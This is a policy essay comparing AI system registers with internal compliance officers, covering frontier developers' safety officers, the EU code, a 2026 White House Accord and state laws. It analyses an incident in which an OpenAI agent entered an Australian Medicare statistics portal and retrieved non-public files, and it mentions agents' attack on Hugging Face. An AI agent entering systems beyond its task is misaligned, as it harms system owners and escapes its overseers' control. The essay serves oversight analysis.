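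An auditor's access to information matters as much as staffing. Board minutes and organisation charts show who is supposed to decide, and written procedures show how. Auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow those procedures, and logs, test results and sometimes the model itself to check whether the technical safeguards work. Each further level of access gives auditors better evidence but exposes more confidential information.

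A company can limit what outside reviewers see. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside testing group, access to some of its models' internal reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, another testing organisation, relied largely on interviews and written answers when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Under professional standards, auditors who cannot see enough evidence must say so and offer only *limited assurance*, a weaker conclusion than a full audit supports.

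In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major AI model releases, so an annual audit of the hacking tests could be three models out of date before the next one. Quarterly audits would keep up better but would take safety staff away from safety work. They suggest combining yearly audits of governance, reviews lasting six to eight weeks after unexpected events, and continuous automated checks on systems such as access logs.

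### Who is responsible under the EU code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, signatories that develop models with systemic risk agree to assign four responsibilities.

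| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks of one's own work, including incidents | The head of research or of products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and challenging them | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

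These responsibilities match the three lines of defence, with the board above them. A developer that follows the code's model allocation must not make an executive responsible for support and monitoring if that executive also runs the business that creates the risk. The Court of Justice limited the other duties of data protection officers because of the same concern. Commitment 8 also calls for enough money and staff, and for a working culture in which people can raise concerns.

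The code lets each signatory decide how to organise and staff the assurance function, as Gomez and colleagues point out. A company could give the job to one overworked person with a senior title. But the company describes who is responsible in the safety framework it submits to the Commission's AI Office, so an official who suspects a problem knows whose job it was. British regulators get the same information from a bank's statements of responsibilities, but they can also penalise the manager personally.

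### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has had a named safety officer since 2023, when it first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of promises about the tests and safeguards its models must have. The version of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten, gave the *Responsible Scaling Officer* these tasks:

- approve decisions to train or release models, based on the assessments of their abilities and safeguards;
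- review major contracts for consistency with the policy;
- see that the policy has enough staff and money;
- receive reports from employees who think the company has broken the policy;
- promptly tell the board of any breach that poses a material risk of catastrophe.

The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. This gave the officer far more power than a data protection officer's right to advise. Employees could report anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to a board member.

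The officer's independence was weaker. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder. Kaplan understood the models and would have been hard to exclude from meetings. But he also helped lead the research that produced them and owned part of the company, so he had a large stake in the work he was checking. Under the EU code's model allocation he would look like a risk owner, and someone else would have to monitor him. The policy did not prohibit dismissing the officer for doing the job, though a co-founder probably needed that protection less than an ordinary employee would.

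Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger safeguards than the company's basic standard, but its policy did not require the officer to report breaches of the policy to a regulator. Because the policy was Anthropic's own, the board could change the officer's duties at any time.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The final text, which follows California's wording, instead requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices. A company can still name an officer, but it can also describe a committee, in which case an inspector who wants to know who approved a release may get a list of several people.

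### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. It fits on one page and sets out four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
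2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The board committee is the most useful part of the Accord's internal oversight. It hears from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so directors can notice when the accounts differ. The second layer adds less because many developers already have safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes. The Accord doesn't require the internal team to be independent of the managers it checks, so the team could be called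 a third line of defense (independent audit) but function as a second (risk management and compliance).

The Accord creates no register. The government knows about these six companies because they signed, but it would not learn from the Accord about a seventh that trained an equally powerful model. The signatories do not have to report incidents or tell the government what their auditors find, and they face no penalty for breaking their commitments. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring.

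Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Meta illustrates one difficulty with the fourth layer, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes and the directors on an independent committee would owe him their seats.

The most detailed criticism, from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the most dangerous abilities out of the review. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do them. Kumari,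 in *US AI accord*, notes that the Accord also names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

The signatories promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, which could fill the gap. But Crowell & Moring warns that competitors who meet to set common rules face antitrust risks. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

For two months the Accord had no public deadlines. On 3 December administration officials met the six signatories, and the White House announced some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have the board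 committee meet by then.

The auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to apply, which is a little odd. A company could use that month to have its auditor criticise a draft, but it could also have the auditor help write the standards and then judge whether the company meets them, which is the conflict Desai described. The dates do make the Accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask why a company has not announced an auditor by New Year.

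The Accord suggests that these steps may be worth turning into law over time. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would restrict state AI laws, already contains several of them, including internal risk management and independent evaluation.

### What California and Illinois add

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and gives outsiders some of what the Accord leaves out. Its main duties fall on large developers, defined by the same computing power and revenue thresholds as in New York's law.

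A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights, uses outside evaluators and organises its internal governance. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. An internal officer's decisions can therefore carry some legal weight even if no rule requires the company to have such an officer. For example, if the framework states that a named executive must approve each release, the company breaks the law by releasing a model without that approval. This liability also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

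Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The ordinary deadline is 15 days from discovery, compared with New York's 72 hours, but both states allow only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whom an internal-officer regime depends on: employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates.

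A safety officer at a Californian developer thus has a protected route to the state, as a data protection officer has to the data protection authority, though neither has to use it. The Californian protection is narrower than the data protection officer's. It covers reporting a danger of this kind but not most of the safety officer's job, which is raising objections in ordinary meetings.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a legal duty to have a yearly audit by an outside auditor, whereas the Accord relies on a promise to hire one. A company that is losing money or racing a competitor therefore can't quietly skip a year. A yearly audit still has the timing problem that Gomez and colleagues describe. Its value will also depend on who the auditors are. California has gone further on this, enacting laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

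### The Medicare disclosure

A June 2026 incident in Australia gives a rough test of these arrangements. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

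OpenAI learned of this in August, when it reviewed old training and testing runs after its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, provide the remaining details. In Australian time, the delay had three parts.

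| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not noticed | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Continuous checks on what agents do |
| OpenAI knows but Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | A deadline for reporting |
| The agency has the email but the Prime Minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | An agreed contact in government |

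The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team may have known about it a few days earlier, which would shorten the first stage and lengthen the second.

More than half of the 92 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to report, so a duty to report could not have helped in that period. An internal audit might have helped if it had already examined whether the company would notice an agent entering someone else's system. But an annual audit could easily have fallen in the wrong month. The automated checks that Gomez and colleagues recommend for fast-changing systems would have had a better chance of catching the intrusion in June. The first layer of the White House Accord now includes a promise of controls against such intrusions.

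During the next 29 days, people at OpenAI knew and could have sent an email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

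An officer with a personal duty to report at once would have had a reason to overrule colleagues who wanted to wait. The Responsible Official at a pathogen laboratory, for example, must report a missing vial immediately, even if the laboratory doesn't yet know where it went. An officer like Anthropic's, who had to inform only the board, might have made no difference for Australia. The report would also have to go to the right recipient, because an American officer who reported to an American regulator would have left someone else to tell the Australian government.

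An incident rule can set a reporting deadline without requiring a compliance officer. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. But New York's rule was not yet in force, and neither state's definition of a critical safety incident seems to cover what happened. Nobody was hurt, and the definitions are generally limited to death, injury, catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The EU code comes closer to covering it, with a first report due within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, but that report goes to the AI Office in Brussels. To help Australia, a rule would have to cover any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, harmful or not, and require the developer to tell the owner.

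Such a reporting rule would still depend on the company looking for breaches. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face embarrassed it. A competitor that never reviewed its old runs would not have found the breach, so its reporting deadline would never have started. A law that penalizes late reports but not a failure to search could make a careful company look worse than a careless one. The law would therefore also need to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and to check them.

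The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI has said it would welcome a reporting duty. It has also promised to notify affected parties immediately and to monitor training more closely. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

A register would have made the least difference to the first two stages. Australia already knew that OpenAI existed. The model was unreleased, so a register of models on sale would have left it out, and a register of training runs would have shown that the model existed but not what it did in June.

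Registration might have shortened the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips about security flaws. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and began testing whether the flaw was real. Nine days passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. New York's register gives officials a contact at the company, but OpenAI needed one in the government. An authority that registers developers can give them an emergency contact when it confirms their entries. Australia could also publish such a contact now, without requiring registration.

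## How the two regimes differ in incentives and accountability

A firm that sells a ranking tool knows far more about it than any official does, and the firm usually loses money by revealing a defect. Under either regime, the firm keeps a good deal of control over what is disclosed, because it writes its own register entry or pays its own compliance officer.

### The ten cases compared

| Case | Contents of the record | Who holds it | Who can see it | Who checks it | Who pays if it is false | Must an officer report outside? |
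|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification under the 1995 directive | Purposes, types of data, recipients | National authority | Anyone, except the security details | The authority, rarely | The controller | Only if in doubt during a prior check |
| Data protection officers under the GDPR | Processing and risk assessments | The firm | The authority, if it asks | The officer, and the authority if it asks | The firm | No, but the officer may consult the authority |
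| US clinical trials | Planned outcomes and results | US government | Anyone | Outside researchers, sometimes the FDA | The sponsor, in theory | No officer |
| US pathogen laboratories | Agents, rooms, work, people with access | CDC and APHIS | Officials | Inspectors, almost yearly | The laboratory | Yes, for losses and certain other events |
| US investment advisers | Clients, assets, owners, disciplinary record | SEC | Anyone, for much of it | SEC examiners, and accountants for some assets | The firm and those who took part | No general duty |
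| EU database of high-risk AI | Provider, purpose, status, instructions | European Commission | Anyone, except police and border entries | National authorities, after filing | The provider | No officer |
| Chinese AI filings | Service, algorithm, security self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration | Anyone, but only a summary | The regulator, which also tests chatbots | The provider | No |
| US federal AI inventory | Purpose, supplier, risk information | Agencies and OMB | Anyone, except withheld uses | OMB and GAO | Nobody pays a fine | Only waivers, to OMB |
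| New York's frontier register | Company names, owners, contacts | DIGIT | Anyone, but only the list of companies | DIGIT | The company | No officer |
| Frontier developers' internal oversight | Test results, safeguards, release decisions | The developer | Managers, directors, auditors | Auditors, where the company has them | The company, for some false statements | No |

In every case, the organisation writes the record about itself. The records that would reveal most about a defect, such as a developer's test results or a data protection officer's file on a ranking tool, stay inside the organisation. Most public entries contain little that could embarrass the filer. Clinical trial entries are the main exception, because sponsors must file both a plan and the results.

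Only the pathogen laboratories have an officer who must personally report the organisation's failures to the state. The closest equivalent is at European device makers, where an officer must ensure that the firm reports serious incidents.

### What firms and regulators gain from weak filings

The makers of the ranking tool can weaken their entry without lying outright. They can describe the tool vaguely, as "recruitment support", so that no later test contradicts the description. They can also classify it narrowly, for instance as only preparing for a human decision, much as American agencies kept 110 AI uses out of the high-impact category. Where the law sets a threshold, a firm can try to stay below it, as a frontier developer could by approving a training run in stages.

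Even leaving the register altogether can cost a large developer little, since a year of New York's daily penalties would come to less than 0.1% of its revenue. A firm with a good product may still prefer a precise entry, because buyers can compare it with a rival's, but this incentive exists only if buyers read the register.

An authority has an incentive to collect filings without reading them, because collecting them is easy and looks like supervision, while reading them takes staff away from handling complaints. German officials rarely opened their data registers, and the SEC never checked Madoff's filing against records he did not control.

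Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare three ways for an authority to handle a firm's safety plan. It can approve the plan in advance, keep it on file without approving it, or ask to see it at a later inspection. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the American FDA, which had fewer resources, checked them afterwards. Keeping plans on file seems the least useful choice, since the firm does the work of filing a plan that nobody reviews, though a dated copy may help investigators after an accident.

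A firm that expects nobody to read its registration entry puts little effort into it, and an official who has read many empty entries has little reason to open the next one, so each habit reinforces the other.

### Whose agent is the officer?

A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. A shop owner who hires a manager and rarely visits has this problem. So does a government that relies on a firm to check the firm's own software for bias.

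Both the firm and the state rely on an internal compliance officer, and their interests can conflict. The firm wants to sell the tool and comply with the law at a reasonable cost. The state wants to know about the tool's bias even if that ruins the sale. The firm decides the officer's salary, promotion and staff, and controls how easily the officer can see the test results.

Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar difficulty with private certifiers, whom firms choose and pay. The authority has to judge whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the certifier should have noticed. An authority that relies on internal officers likewise has to judge whether they should have noticed a firm's failure to comply.

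*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed making the compliance officer answer more to the state. Each company would write its own safety rules, a public agency would approve them, and a compliance group inside the company would enforce them. The group's director would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled the group, and failing to do so would be a crime. The agency would spend most of its time checking that the group was independent and tough enough.

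Braithwaite added several protections against pressure from the employer:

- senior compliance staff, not the local chief executive, would decide a compliance officer's appointment, dismissal and bonus;
- the company might have to give the agency its reasons for dismissing a compliance director;
- the director could have to declare every quarter that the company had corrected or reported every violation the group found.

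He conceded that managers could still make an officer's life miserable by refusing travel, moving offices or reshuffling staff. But he had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, and had seen drug companies where compliance staff often won. At some American firms, only the president could overrule the quality director's decision on a batch of drugs, and only in writing, and a president would be foolish to risk the blame for injured patients to save one batch.

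That protection would probably be weaker at an AI company. A batch is a small part of a drug company's sales, but a new frontier model may be its developer's most valuable product, so the developer's chief executive would have a much stronger reason to sign the order.

In *Agency, Authority, and Compliance* (2020), Fordham University law professor Griffith makes the opposite complaint, that officers are too close to regulators. Griffith points out that compliance departments grew largely because prosecutors and regulators demanded them. In an extreme case, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed in 2018 to hire a compliance team chosen by the US Commerce Department and answerable to it for ten years.

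Compliance officers who fear personal penalties, and whose profession grows with every new rule, may follow an agency's informal advice as if it were law. According to Griffith, this lets agencies impose rules without the public consultation and cost analysis that American law requires. He would make the compliance chief report to the company's top lawyer, who would separate legal duties from suggestions and decide whether the suggestions were worth the cost. He would also stop governments from telling companies how to organise compliance.

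Griffith is right that officers face pressure from both sides and can use each side as an excuse to the other. But his remedy deals with officers who do too much, and it would give the employer more control over those who do too little. Peter Madoff certified reviews he had never done, and Thomas Haider gave in to MoneyGram's sales department. A lawyer who considered only the company's interests might have made either failure more likely. Shareholders' losses from excessive caution and the regulator's legal limits matter little to a rejected job applicant, who cannot hire or dismiss anyone in this arrangement.

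### The chance that an authority learns of a defect

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the officer must report. It assumes that the ranking tool has a serious bias and that each regime operates alone.

| Regime | Invented probabilities | Chance that the authority learns of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Authority knows the tool exists (0.9) × inspects it (0.05) × finds the bias (0.5) | 2.25% |
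| Officer who may report | Officer finds the bias (0.6) × reports it (0.05) | 3% |
| Officer who must report | Officer finds the bias (0.6) × reports it (0.5) | 30% |

An inspection rate of 5% is plausible. Braithwaite notes that in 1969 the SEC inspected only 5.5% of the securities dealers that did not belong to the industry's own supervisory body. The other figures are guesses, and nobody has measured them for AI.

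The first two regimes are so close that small changes can reverse their order. If the authority inspected one tool in fifteen instead of one in twenty, the register would match the officer who may report. If half of the firms ignored the duty to appoint an officer, that officer's figure would fall to 1.5%, below the register's. The figure would also fall if some officers, like the compliance chief Peter Madoff, found and reported nothing.

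With frequent inspections, registration can work better than even an officer who must report. The American pathogen programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024. If each covered a different one of its 230 organisations, the inspection rate was about 85%, and the calculation becomes 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.5, or 38%. No authority could afford to inspect every hiring tool at that rate, but it might be able to afford it for a dozen frontier developers.

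The 2.25% also includes defects the authority might have found without the register. Suppose officials would have heard of 40% of the tools through advertisements and complaints. Without a register, they would discover 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1%, of the defects, so the register adds only 1.25 percentage points. It would add almost nothing for town councils' data files, because German officials could assume those files existed.

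Learning of a defect is only useful if someone then fixes it, and an officer can often arrange that without the authority. Take 10,000 biased tools. The officers find 6,000 of the biases, and suppose managers fix half of those when asked. That removes 3,000 before anyone calls the authority. If the officers' reports are spread evenly over fixed and unfixed defects, and the authority gets every defect it hears of fixed, the totals are:

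- 225 with a register;
- 3,150 with officers who may report;
- 4,500 with officers who must report.

Most of the officers' advantage therefore comes from repairs inside the firm, which no public record would show. That advantage depends heavily on the assumption that managers fix half of what they hear about. If they fixed nothing, officers who are allowed to report would remove 300 biases, barely more than a register would. The count also leaves out defects that firms fix because they fear inspection, so it may understate the register's effect.

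A duty to report can also backfire by making programmers afraid to talk to the officers. If officers then find only 40% of the biases instead of 60%, managers fix 2,000 and the authority deals with another 1,000. The total of 3,000 is slightly lower than if reporting had remained optional, although the authority hears of 2,000 biases instead of 300. A legislature that judged the duty by the number of reports would therefore wrongly conclude that it had worked.

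### Regulating through the firm's own management

An internal compliance officer is one way to carry out what Coglianese and Lazer call *management-based regulation*, in which the law requires firms to look for risks and plan how to control them. More familiar rules prescribe a technology, such as a filter on a chimney, or a result, such as a limit on smoke. Prescribing a technology suits industries where firms are much alike, and prescribing a result suits harms that officials can easily measure. Management-based regulation suits cases where firms differ widely and officials cannot easily measure the harm.

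Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that firms should plan, test and monitor their own AI systems, because these systems vary widely and may change after release. A film recommender, for example, has little in common with a self-driving car. They add that a ban on using race in a model may fail to prevent discrimination, because the model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. They see the AI Act's duty to manage risks throughout a system's life as an early example of their approach.

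The theory also predicts when a firm needs legal pressure to act. Testing the ranking tool for bias costs money, and fixing a bias may save money or cost more. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, these costs and savings give four possibilities.

| | Fixing the problem pays | Fixing the problem costs money |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm expects testing to pay** | No duty needed | Duty to fix |
| **The firm expects testing not to pay** | Duty to test | Duty to test and to fix |

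Requiring a firm to fix the problems it finds is risky on its own, because the firm can avoid the duty by not looking for problems or by hiding the results. The authority therefore also needs some way to see the testing.

Suppose a test costs €30,000, and the firm expects it to reveal a bias that would cost another €50,000 to remove because a large customer likes the current rankings. The firm will remove a known bias only if the expected penalty for leaving it in place exceeds €50,000. It will test only if the expected penalty for not testing exceeds €80,000, the combined cost of the test and the removal.

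The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. If that chance were 2.25%, as with the register above, the fine for not testing would have to exceed about €3.6 million. If it were 30%, with an officer who must report, about €267,000 would be enough. The AI Act limits the fine for a small firm with a turnover of €10 million to €300,000, so in this example the fine would deter the firm only if it had such an officer.

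Some evidence suggests that requiring firms to plan can work. Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found less toxic pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and another that linked food safety planning to fewer illnesses. Massachusetts requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had planned. That figure is self-reported, and a facility counted even if it carried out only one small project.

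Critics doubt that internal compliance usually achieves this much. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) examined American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. She found little evidence that such programmes deter misconduct and argued that they may largely be window dressing. Companies and their compliance staff also help decide what a vague law means in practice, and they have an interest in choosing a convenient interpretation. Laufer (1999) observed that companies tend to treat compliance as a kind of insurance. A company with good insurance may take less care, so if having a compliance officer reduces the penalty for a biased tool, the company could have less incentive to remove the bias.

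Supporters of the approach accept part of this criticism. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing supervision firms may "go through the motions", and they call for audits by regulators or other outsiders. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash say the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the main form of environmental protection.

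The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because some of the harms they cover are easier to measure than others. Researchers can count illnesses and tonnes of chemicals, so they can tell whether a planning duty reduced them, but nobody has a similar count of applicants rejected by biased software. According to the theory, management-based regulation is suited to harms that are hard to measure, but symbolic compliance is also hardest to detect in those cases.

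### Accountability to regulators, the public and those harmed

A regulator learns from a register which hiring tools exist and who makes them. A compliance officer can explain what is wrong with one of those tools, but the regulator will hear about it only if it asks, or if the officer chooses or is required to report it.

The public benefits directly only from an open register. Outside researchers compared entries in the American federal inventory, but could not have done the same with data protection officers' files. The factories in Massachusetts also keep their plans for toxic chemicals confidential. A closed register, such as the one McKernon and colleagues proposed, would likewise not let outsiders compare entries.

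People harmed by a system need more than either group does. The rejected applicant has to learn that a tool scored her, which tool it was and whether it treated her unfairly, and then needs a way to seek a remedy. The EU database can help her find the maker only if the employer tells her the product's name, and it contains nothing about her application.

If the employer has a data protection officer, a job applicant can write to that officer, who can look at her file and ask a recruiter to read her CV again. This may be her quickest remedy, but the officer is an employee of the company she is complaining about and cannot order it to pay her compensation.

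If someone harmed by a biased AI tool sues, either regime may supply evidence. A dated register entry can show what the maker claimed about the tool. A compliance officer's memo can show that the company knew about the bias and ignored it, which is much more damaging. A company may therefore prefer its officer to raise problems by phone rather than in writing, so a duty to keep written records matters to the people harmed as well as to inspectors.

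### The argument for replacing registers with officers

Someone who wants to abolish registration and require officers instead could argue as follows:

1. A register entry does not reveal defects.
2. People inside a firm find more defects than inspectors do.
3. An officer with enough protection gets those defects fixed or reported.
4. The money firms spend on filing would prevent more harm if they spent it on officers.

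The claim about register entries holds for most of the ten cases but not for clinical trials, where outsiders can compare the plan with the results.

Braithwaite gives good examples of insiders finding more than government inspectors. At the Australian branch of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came twice a year without warning and usually stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. A quality manager at another plant suspected that laboratory workers who measured a drug at 80% strength were writing down 100%. He slipped weak samples into their work to see whether they would report them, which a government inspector had no power to do. But many of these examples come from reputable companies in an industry where a bad product can quickly drive customers away. An AI company whose customers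 like a biased ranking has less reason to send such inspectors.

Whether officers act on what they find depends on their position. Braithwaite pointed to American coal mines, where examiners employed by the company regularly recorded serious violations in reports that government inspectors read, though they probably left some out. Haider shows that authority over the business is not enough if an officer will not use it. It is reasonable to assume that an officer with a clear duty to report will act, but much less so for one who can only advise.

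The argument about money fails for simple registers. Abolishing the €100 form for an exempt AI system in the EU would save only enough to pay for an hour or two of an officer's time. The argument is stronger against a register that demands long technical files, or one as expensive as the American register of pathogen laboratories, but much of the American register's cost is for security and inspections that an officer could not replace.

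### The argument for keeping registers

A defender of registers can accept that officers find more defects and still oppose the exchange:

1. An authority cannot supervise an officer at a firm it does not know about.
2. Officers are most likely to give way when a product matters most to the firm.
3. Someone outside the firm must then discover the problem, and needs to know which system to examine.

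The authority could keep a list of compliance officers, as data protection authorities can today. The list would help an inspector find the right person at a firm that obeys the law, but it would omit any firm that had not appointed an officer. It also would not show whether a firm sold a ranking tool or a payroll program unless the authority added product names, which would make the list a register of systems.

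Compliance officers do not always give way under pressure, and they are in a stronger position if they are personally liable or if only the chief executive may overrule them, and only in writing. These protections work best in large firms. Braithwaite accepted that a small business cannot support an independent compliance group, and wanted government inspectors to keep visiting such firms directly, which would require inspectors to know which firms to visit. A firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a ten-person company can sell a ranking tool to hundreds of employers.

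A register lets an authority inspect firms that nobody has complained about. Opponents of registers can answer that complaints and whistleblowers will lead inspectors to the worst systems. They sometimes do, but few rejected applicants know enough to complain, and a small firm may have no employee willing to risk their job by reporting a problem.

Knowing where to look is not enough, since the SEC examined Madoff repeatedly without finding his fraud. The defender's argument is therefore a better case for a short, accurate list of systems than for long filings. Braithwaite's scheme relied on internal compliance groups more than any of the ten cases does, but it also included a public register of the rules each company had written.
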